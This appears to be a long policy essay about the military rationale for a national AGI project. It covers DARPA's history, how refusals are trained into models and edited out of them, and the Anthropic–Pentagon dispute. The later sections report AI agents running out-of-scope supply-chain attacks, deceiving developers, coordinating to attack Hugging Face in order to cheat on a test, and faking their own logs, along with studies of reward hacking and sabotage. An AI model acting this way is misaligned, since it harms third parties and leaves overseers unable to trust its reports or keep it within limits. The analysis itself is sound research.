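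The best chance to turn the project toward civilian work would come when a rival dropped out, but someone would need to have planned for it. Barnett and Scher devote part of their research agenda to how a national project could change course, mostly because they think continuing would be too dangerous. Neither they nor Hastings-Woodhouse says who would get the project's computers and staff if the race ended peacefully, and its military users would already be in a position to ask for them.

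## ARPA after Sputnik and the mixed record of DARPA

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972, is a small agency in the Defense Department that has funded research on military grounds since 1958. Its record is probably the best historical test of whether a military rationale leads to military products, since its projects have included both a stealth aircraft and the forerunner of the internet.

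### Eight months as a space agency

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and a second satellite a month later. Many Americans blamed the delay in their own program on the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had spent years duplicating one another's missiles. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy established ARPA on February 7, 1958. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's computing research, the agency was at first meant to restrain the services' enthusiasm for technology. The Army, for example, proposed building a base on the Moon, arguing that soldiers should always take the high ground.

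The agency's own accounts differ on its first tasks. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists space technology, missile defense and solid rocket propellants, while a sixtieth-anniversary publication, *DARPA*, lists nuclear test detection instead of propellants. According to SpaceNews, ARPA's first director, the former General Electric executive Roy Johnson, thought the agency's job was to put up satellites.

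NASA's chronology dates President Eisenhower's first public call for a civilian space agency to November 1957, before ARPA existed. He proposed NASA to Congress the following April. NASA opened on October 1, 1958, and ARPA gave up the civilian space program less than eight months after its founding. DARPA's *History and Timeline* includes two of the projects that moved to NASA, the rocket program of Wernher von Braun's team and TIROS, the first weather satellites.

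TIROS shows that an agency founded for military reasons could start civilian work. But the president had to create another agency to make space exploration a civilian program. The argument about default products allows for this kind of deliberate intervention.

### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

In 1961 the Defense Department asked ARPA to study command and control, the systems commanders use to receive information and give orders. The next year ARPA hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, to run this work. Most computers then processed jobs in batches, and users waited hours for an answer. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems together in real time. He expected the armed forces to benefit, but his ambitions went far beyond military uses, and he turned the assignment into a general computer science program, the Information Processing Techniques Office.

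The office supported a few universities for years, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told ARPA only in general terms what it would do with the money. Once the money arrived, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it".

This office started the ARPANET, which linked computers at different research sites. Robert Taylor, its third director, later said he got $1 million for the network in 1966 after a twenty-minute talk with ARPA's director. The network carried its first message in October 1969, and its first users were researchers ARPA was already funding. Roland and Shiman write that it developed without direct military support, "let alone demand". The military services became interested once it worked, and the Defense Communications Agency took over its operation in 1975.

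Stephen Lukasik, who directed ARPA in the early 1970s, disagreed. He wrote in a 2011 article that the agency had paid for the network to improve military command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Both accounts can be true, since the director who approved the money may have had a military reason the researchers didn't share. No military command had written a requirement for the network, so the researchers could build what they found useful.

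Military needs had more influence on the next stage. Forces on the move couldn't plug into telephone lines, so the office paid for networks that used radio and satellites, and these had to exchange data with the ARPANET. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed TCP/IP, a set of rules for connecting separate networks, to make this possible. The military adopted it as a standard in 1980, and the internet still runs on it.

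### Rifles, seismographs and stealth aircraft

The users of Project Agile, which ARPA began in 1961, knew what they wanted. Its staff developed equipment and tactics for fighting guerrillas, mostly in Vietnam. In 1962 they sent 1,000 AR-15 rifles to South Vietnamese troops for trials, and the favorable results helped persuade the American military to adopt a version of the rifle, the M16. Roland and Shiman also mention a radar that could penetrate jungle foliage and a quiet surveillance aircraft. Agile's early herbicide tests preceded a decade of spraying with Agent Orange and other chemicals, which did lasting harm to civilians and soldiers. Lukasik closed most of the project and moved the rest into a new office for tactical technology.

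Project Vela began in 1959 with an equally definite purpose, to detect nuclear tests. Its users were the officials negotiating a test ban and the Air Force unit that monitored Soviet explosions. They needed much better seismology to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and federal funding for the field grew about thirtyfold in two years. Vela paid for roughly 120 standardized seismograph stations in some 60 countries. Scientists everywhere could use the records, which helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics. ARPA also launched satellites to watch for explosions in space. Roland and Shiman credit the agency with helping convince Congress that atmospheric tests were detectable, which made it easier to approve the 1963 treaty banning them.

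Vela shows that military users don't only want weapons. Governments seeking security sometimes want to check what their rivals are doing, and the tools for this can be harmless and scientifically valuable. An AGI project might similarly have to develop ways to verify an international agreement, if someone with authority asked for them.

Stealth followed the expected pattern. In 1975 DARPA paid Lockheed and Northrop $1.5 million each to design an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Lockheed's prototype flew in December 1977. The services had been reluctant to take up the idea, so DARPA developed it further than usual before the Air Force ordered the F-117. The government didn't acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988. Although Lockheed's design method drew on a paper that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in 1962, the secret program produced very little of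 use to civilians.

### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s many members of Congress thought the Defense Department had too much money and too little supervision. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana wanted the department to concentrate on military work and leave support for basic research to agencies such as the National Science Foundation. In November 1969 Congress adopted his amendment as section 203 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1970. The amendment barred the department from using the act's funds for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

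The department didn't apply the Mansfield Amendment as a ban on basic research, though Roland and Shiman describe it as one. At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the results. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) found that officials had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and rejected 434.

| Organization | Projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Share rejected |
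|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The rejected projects accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2%, of that year's basic research budget, and officials had already committed most of that money. That figure somewhat understates the effect, because many of the projects would have continued for years. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million. It also stopped studying how whistling swans might collide with aircraft. The Navy ended a study of diet and tooth decay, partly because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit.

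The department never defined a "direct and apparent relationship", and officials constantly disagreed about what it meant. After a field office rejected 28 projects with current funding, Army headquarters reinstated half of them. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant to a military mission. GAO doubted some of ARPA's claims of military relevance, including its claim for a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists.

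ARPA's director testified that he had already steered its research toward defense in 1967 and 1968, before the amendment. Congress weakened the amendment's requirement in 1970, so that research needed only a potential military relationship in the opinion of the defense secretary. But the amendment changed how researchers described their work. Larry Roberts, who managed the ARPANET, recalled that it created considerable paperwork and made the office add development projects to help defend its research. The office emphasized possible impact over theory in its submissions to Congress about AI.

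George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, made a larger change. He required every project to have milestones and concrete deliverables, and he cut speech research when it missed its targets. By his account, AI researchers told him to give money to good people and not ask questions, which he thought irresponsible. The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to around 40% during his tenure, and was 42% in fiscal 1980.

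The amendment may have encouraged this shift, but it can't explain all of it, since ARPA had already changed direction before the amendment and Heilmeier arrived six years after it. Anger over Vietnam and distrust of government after Watergate also contributed to it. An AGI project with loose aims could also become more military under a director like Heilmeier, without any new law.

### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

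The closest precedent for a national AGI project is Strategic Computing, a program on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. It began with Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 and thought that microchips, computers with many processors and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982, when his office's annual budget was $82 million, he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million on them over six years.

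DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea but doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it was for. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn thought naming applications in advance was largely futile, because nobody could predict what the research would find, but that he added some to later drafts. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip design specialist, rewrite the plan.

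Kahn thought that better chips would allow better computers, which would run better AI, and that military uses would follow. In Conway's version, finished that October, military applications would instead determine what the AI had to do, and the AI would determine what computers and chips the program needed.

Cooper and Kahn could also point to a foreign rival. In 1981 Japan had announced its Fifth Generation program to build intelligent computers, and many in Congress feared that Japan would take over computing as it had consumer electronics. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. But Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. In one draft Kahn made the Soviet Union the rival instead. Congress therefore funded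 an AI program partly to compete with Japan, even though the program's own leaders didn't think Japan was ahead. This is a good reason to check claims about China before funding another AI program.

### Three demonstrations and a general base

The plan had one military demonstration for each service. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as intended to appeal to the services.

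| Demonstration | Service | Promise in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Cross 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Crossed about 600 meters of rough ground at 3 km/h in 1987; DARPA ended the project soon afterward |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a pilot with navigation, tactics and aircraft systems in real time | Worked in simulators, but the Air Force never put it into service |
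| Battle management | Navy | Assess both sides' forces, compare strike options and draft plans | Pacific Fleet staff used part of it to find replacements for unavailable ships |

The vehicle alone needed an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists) that could process 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems could process only 50 to 100. The engineers had to design the vehicle before the computers and software it would depend on existed. They might end up with nothing if they relied on breakthroughs, but a project that used existing parts would hardly be advanced research.

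Two members of a Defense Science Board panel had warned of problems with the program. Robert Everett, president of the research company MITRE, thought the military needed to understand its problems better more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the program would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready to be solved. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility worried instead that the program would succeed and produce "killer robots". Its members suspected that the scouting vehicle would soon become a robot tank.

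Kahn's May 1983 draft allotted $130.5 million of the first phase's $689 million, or 19%, to the demonstrations used to sell the program to Congress. Nearly all the rest was for general technology. The plan gave universities only 25% to 30% of the money and industry most of the remainder.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its leaders dropped the weaker parts, renamed the effort "high performance computing" and adopted a set of "grand challenges" as its new goal. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and prone to errors on unfamiliar cases. Thinking Machines, a company that used DARPA money to build a computer with up to 65,536 processors, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

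The general research had more lasting results. Supercomputers came to rely on many processors working at once, as do the machines that train AI models today. In 1988 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize about 1,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker, far short of the plan's target of 10,000 but an important step toward commercial speech recognition. The program also supported MOSIS, an existing service that let university researchers and students have their own chip designs manufactured cheaply. Carnegie Mellon's researchers kept working on self-driving vehicles after DARPA gave up on the Army's.

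The armed forces got some value too. In the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War, they used DART, a DARPA-funded tool for planning the movement of troops and cargo. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI. That claim is hard to check, but DART was clearly more useful than the robot scout.

Strategic Computing is some evidence against the prediction that military rationales produce weapons. The program was justified by military advantage, but it spent most of its money on general technology, and civilians probably gained more from it than soldiers did. However, its managers tried to build military products, and mostly failed because computers weren't good enough. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature. A project that succeeded in building AGI wouldn't have this limitation, because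 an AGI could presumably also act as a pilot's associate.

General research can also end up in weapons programs. Kahn had planned to develop gallium arsenide chips, which resist radiation better than silicon ones. In 1984 this work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program.

### When civilians benefited

DARPA's programs helped civilians most when researchers published openly, universities did much of the work, program managers had wide freedom, and nobody specified the product too closely. The ARPANET met all four conditions. Its designers circulated their technical notes to anyone interested, and students who had worked on it took what they knew to companies and other universities. The managers of the Agile and stealth programs also had wide freedom, but they had military users in mind, and stealth was secret.

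Vela's requirement was quite strict, yet the program transformed seismology because scientists could see the data. Openness may therefore matter more than a vague goal, though one case is weak evidence. Civilians also needed an organization willing to take over the work. NASA did this for weather satellites, and the National Science Foundation helped spread the internet through American universities in the 1980s.

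A secret AGI project would have to give up open publication first, to protect its methods from spies. The loss would be smaller than in 1969, because frontier laboratories already keep most of their best methods private.

University researchers would probably have a small role, since few campuses have the necessary computing power or security. The few hundred core researchers in Aschenbrenner's plan would learn a great deal, but secrecy rules could prevent them from using that knowledge elsewhere, whereas the graduate students ARPA funded could start companies.

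Of the conditions ARPA worked under, its managers' freedom is the most likely to carry over to a national AGI project. Secrecy can even increase that freedom by limiting congressional oversight, as it did for the leaders of the Manhattan Project. But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from seeing how the managers used their freedom.

The fourth condition could hold at first. "AGI leadership" is at least as vague as anything Licklider promised, and a general model needs no military specification. Pressure to be specific would come later, when someone like Cooper had to explain to Congress what the next large sum would buy. The loss of any of the four conditions might be a warning to outsiders that the project was turning toward weapons.

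Secret work can eventually reach civilians. ARPA helped start Corona, a spy satellite program that returned its first photographs in 1960. The government declassified the images in 1995, and archaeologists have since used them to find ancient sites. The photographs were still valuable after 35 years because they recorded landscapes that had since changed. An AI model would probably lose most of its value in a few years, so civilians would need access to it much sooner.

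### The successes people remember

Arguments from DARPA's record tend to emphasize the ARPANET because it became part of ordinary life. But until the mid-1980s, computer science usually received only about a tenth of the agency's budget, and most of the rest went to aerospace and weapons technology. Measured by spending, DARPA looks much more like a conventional military agency than its reputation suggests. Even within the computing office, according to Roland and Shiman, most ideas failed, and the small share that succeeded had to justify the rest.

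Secret programs, whether they succeeded or failed, are missing from the public record until someone declassifies them. DARPA also has reasons to be careful about its history. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's book, but Howard Frank, who later headed its computing office, wanted to cancel the contract because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files and found better documents in former employees' garages and attics. They insisted on reaching their own conclusions, which makes the book more credible, but some failures may have left no papers for them to find.

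It's also hard to know what would have happened without military money. The British scientist Donald Davies independently developed packet switching, the method the ARPANET used to send data, in the 1960s. In the early 1980s Kahn didn't foresee the importance of the personal computer, and private companies soon spent far more on it than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. Yet the web spread over the internet, which DARPA had paid to develop. Private investment has already developed AI much further than it had developed computer networks by 1969, so a national AGI project would have a weaker claim to credit for any civilian benefits that followed than the ARPANET's builders had.

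## Training one model both to attack and to refuse

A national AGI project would probably build a general model much like the ones companies already sell, and those models refuse many of the tasks a military would give them. In what is called safety training, companies train their models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, to stay within the limits set in their instructions, and to be honest about what they have done. A project that wanted help with attacks would have to weaken the refusals, which might also make the model less honest or less likely to stay within its limits.

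### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which leaves it about as ready to continue a bomb-making manual as a recipe. Next they train it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Then people or other models score its answers, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the graders give low scores to helpful answers about nerve agents, the model learns to refuse such questions. It will also refuse similar questions that weren't in the training data, so it may not tell an Army medic how to treat nerve agent poisoning.

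Companies also put filters around the model, usually programs called classifiers that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A company can switch off a classifier without changing the model, but it has to retrain the model or edit its weights to remove a learned refusal.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse soldiers' questions. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The table gives some of the results. The remaining replies were mostly vague or blank.

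| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, tuned for military use | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, edited to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% |

Among the public models, a Chinese one was the least likely to refuse to help American soldiers. These figures overstate how often models would refuse soldiers in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. But the differences between models are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that refusal rates depend heavily on each company's choices.

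EdgeRunner 20B started as an open model from OpenAI, and further training on military material barely changed its refusal rate. FitzGerald and colleagues then edited its weights to weaken the refusals. This raised the share of military questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by about 2%. A stronger edit raised the share answered to 93%, but performance on the other tasks fell by 14%. The researchers examined the new errors and found that the model's reasoning was wrong more often. They concluded that the later training of a military model should leave out the data that teaches these refusals.

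An army that bought a finished model would find it expensive to remove the model's refusals, because it would have to redo much of the developer's work. It would be easier for a national project that controlled the training from the start, because its managers could leave the refusals out. Nobody would later have to make a visible decision to remove them.

### Four ways to help an authorized attacker

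One option is a separate version of the model that refuses less. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber for people who defend computer systems, and described it in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* as "trained to be cyber-permissive". Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May, and OpenAI said at first that it was mainly more permissive and shouldn't be much better at cyber work than the ordinary GPT-5.5. By late June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the company was calling an updated version both more permissive and more capable.

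Anthropic makes separate versions of Claude for government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that they can run in top-secret settings. Anthropic says they "refuse less" with classified information and went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is a much smaller change than training a model to attack, because a model can agree to summarize a report marked secret for an analyst and still refuse to write malware.

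Training a separate version of the model to attack leaves the public version's refusals unchanged. But the company then has to guard a second set of weights, which would be more useful to a thief than the public version's.

Companies can also decide what a model refuses based on who the customer is. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which vetted security workers met fewer refusals. By April, the company was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what the models do to checking who uses them.

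OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write working attack code for a published software flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool to find vulnerable systems. It wrote the code for a vetted user. When asked to run the attack on a live system, GPT-5.5 refused even with vetted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it. Defenders need this capability because attacking a system is often the best way to test whether a repair worked, but the same code would also break into an unrepaired system.

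A military could easily vet users because it already knows who is on its classified networks. Vetting would confirm that a user is an officer in Cyber Command, but not that the officer has permission to attack a particular target.

A third approach is to build one capable model and remove its safeguards for chosen users. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest how well such a model could carry out cyberattacks. In December 2026 it reported on tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

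The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. Nobody was watching it for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that a national project would need a special program to build a cyber weapon. Turning off the safeguards on a general model might be enough, and the project could still use that model with its safeguards on to write civilian software.

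The most ambitious option is to have the model judge whether a person has the authority to make a request. A model that did this well could help a military tester and refuse a criminal who sent the same request. But anyone can claim to have permission, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In AISI tests published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked a target outside its assignment. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was still some improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which never did.

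Armed forces have better ways to confirm an order, such as codes and signatures that a separate system can check. A military project would probably combine these checks with a vetted network and removable filters, because that would be cheaper than maintaining a second model and wouldn't depend on the model's judgment. The model would still have to stay within the approved order.

### Whether bad habits spread

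Training a model for attack may also change its other behavior, and the main evidence for this is research on "emergent misalignment." *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues took safety-trained models and trained them further on answers containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model from Alibaba.

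Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code with an educational framing that gave the flaws a legitimate purpose. Neither produced the wider bad behavior. The educational set matters more for a military project because it shows that a model can learn to produce harmful material without becoming harmful in general. The wider bad behavior seems to come from learning to be the kind of assistant that slips flaws into the work of someone who trusts it.

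In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same spread in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. The damage seems reversible. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's earlier behavior.

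In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether changing the stated reason also works in more realistic training. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned full marks. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage research code in 12% of runs when the researchers gave it work on detecting cheats. When they repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

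These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model for authorized attacks. The developers would want the model to keep the narrow skill, and they could describe each training task as an order from a legitimate commander. But the comparison with military work is loose, because a cyber weapon is meant to harm someone even if the user asked for it openly, while code written for a class harms nobody. None of these experiments trained a model to attack real adversaries under lawful orders.

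A model trained on thousands of attacks justified by a line about authorization might also learn that such a line justifies anything. GPT-6 Astra treated an automated reply as permission, which is the kind of mistake such a model would make, but nobody has shown that its training caused it.

### Attacks outside the assignment

In September, AISI tested OpenAI's models on simulated cybersecurity tasks with their classifiers off. It was looking for attacks that went beyond the task, in particular supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only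 certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a full attack on other targets.

The figures don't establish that stronger cyber training made Astra less obedient, because Astra also differs from Sol in its general ability, its data and many other parts of its training. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skillful model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to attack. The tasks also encouraged unusual methods, since the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI warned that the model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

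OpenAI, however, calls Astra better aligned than Sol and says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, but adds that Astra searched for login credentials more often. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem. A military would care a great deal about how the model behaves when hacking.

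The incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, was much larger and involved real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) on a test of hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

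The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks soon worked out another way to compute the answers, but they had read the published paper about the test and expected a scorer to check their method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them broke into another company's systems.

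This doesn't isolate the effect of offensive training either. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI withheld some details of that model's training. METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in some cases to work with other agents, which might explain why they took instructions from strangers on a message board. Rewards for passing tests are another possible cause, and fit the Anthropic experiment on cheating fairly well. The filters against cyberattacks were off for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most of the other agents. That helps explain why nothing stopped those agents, but it doesn't explain why they attempted attacks.

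Sometimes the instructions are at fault too. In an earlier AISI exercise, which compared seven models over 122 runs, some agents attacked real systems on the internet. OpenAI notes that AISI had given them live internet access without explicit instructions on how they could use it. The programmer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, given the open access and the disabled classifiers. He is probably right about that exercise, but at Hugging Face the agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

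To find out whether offensive training is the cause, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in that part of their data and compare their behavior. The Decoder reports that METR has called for experiments of this kind after serious incidents. A national project would have the computing power to run them on smaller models before training a large one for attack.

### Refusal, obedience and honesty

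A model can have some good habits and lack others, though developers often speak of models as more or less "safe". In the Hugging Face incident, both main models ignored limits that they had been able to state correctly, even though neither was "helpful-only", meaning a version trained to help with anything. OpenAI sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public.

The agents were also dishonest about their work. At least 20% of those METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, though only in small trials. AISI has found a milder but more widespread form of this problem. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

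It is harder to say whether a model that refuses less also lies more. FitzGerald and colleagues' edited model scored 13% lower on a test of popular misconceptions. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model became less honest, because a model can repeat a common myth without any intent to deceive. The researchers also didn't test whether the edited model stayed within its orders. A military buyer would need to test refusal, honesty and obedience to orders separately, because a low refusal rate doesn't show whether a model will hit only the targets it has been given.

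### Why armed forces might pay for safety

Officers have strong reasons to want a weapon that does only what they tell it to do. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. An AI agent that attacked systems beyond its target could cause similar damage, or start a crisis with a country that had no part in the conflict. Commanders also need accurate reports. An agent that faked its records to pass a test might falsely report that it had disabled an air defense radar.

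On this view, a military AGI project would do more for safety than a commercial one. Armed forces already test weapons extensively, and DARPA has funded research on AI systems that can explain their decisions and on defenses against attempts to fool them. Companies that sell to the government understand what it wants. Anthropic's head of public sector business, for example, described the Claude Gov models as "safe, reliable, and capable". Even FitzGerald and colleagues, who want models never to refuse legitimate military questions, would keep other safety behaviors, such as not revealing personal information.

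I expect this to hold best for obedience to limits, where military and public interests overlap most. An agent that stays inside its assigned network is safer for everyone, and a method for keeping it there could also be useful in civilian models. A project racing a rival might cut testing short, but it would still want its agents to obey.

The argument is weaker for honesty. A military wants its systems to tell their own commanders the truth, but it may also want them to deceive an enemy with false messages or fake identities. Developers would have to teach a model to lie to some people but never to others. Research on emergent misalignment gives reason to worry that the lying would spread, and some reason to hope that a clear statement of purpose would contain it.

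Military and public interests differ most over refusal. American soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, and a model trained never to refuse a commander lacks this safeguard. A single officer with thousands of obedient agents could do things that once needed the cooperation of many soldiers, any of whom might have refused. This makes such a model different from a rifle, which nobody expects to refuse because the law holds its user responsible. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out partly over who should set the limits on such a model.

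Armed forces have faced a similar conflict between reliability and control with nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, so that nobody could use them without a code. Some officers disliked the locks because they might fail when the weapons were needed. A military may likewise care more that an AI weapon works when ordered than that it refuses to work for the wrong person.

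## Disputes over who sets the limits on military use

The Pentagon has lost a major AI supplier twice since 2018 in disputes over military use. Google left a drone project after its employees protested. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose, and the government then tried to bar the company from all federal work. Anthropic sued, and the court filings contain an unusually detailed account of what a military customer asks for when a supplier resists.

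### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed some military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

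Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and did not need outside approval to do so. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

### What Anthropic's terms allowed

The Pentagon's AI office made awards to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. It described the work only in general terms, as developing AI agents for a range of military tasks.

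Anthropic's terms are the best known because of its lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the July award was a two-year agreement to integrate AI across the department. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting AI choose and attack people without human involvement.

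These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use. Officials didn't treat the limits as a danger at the time. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

### The demand and the refusal

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

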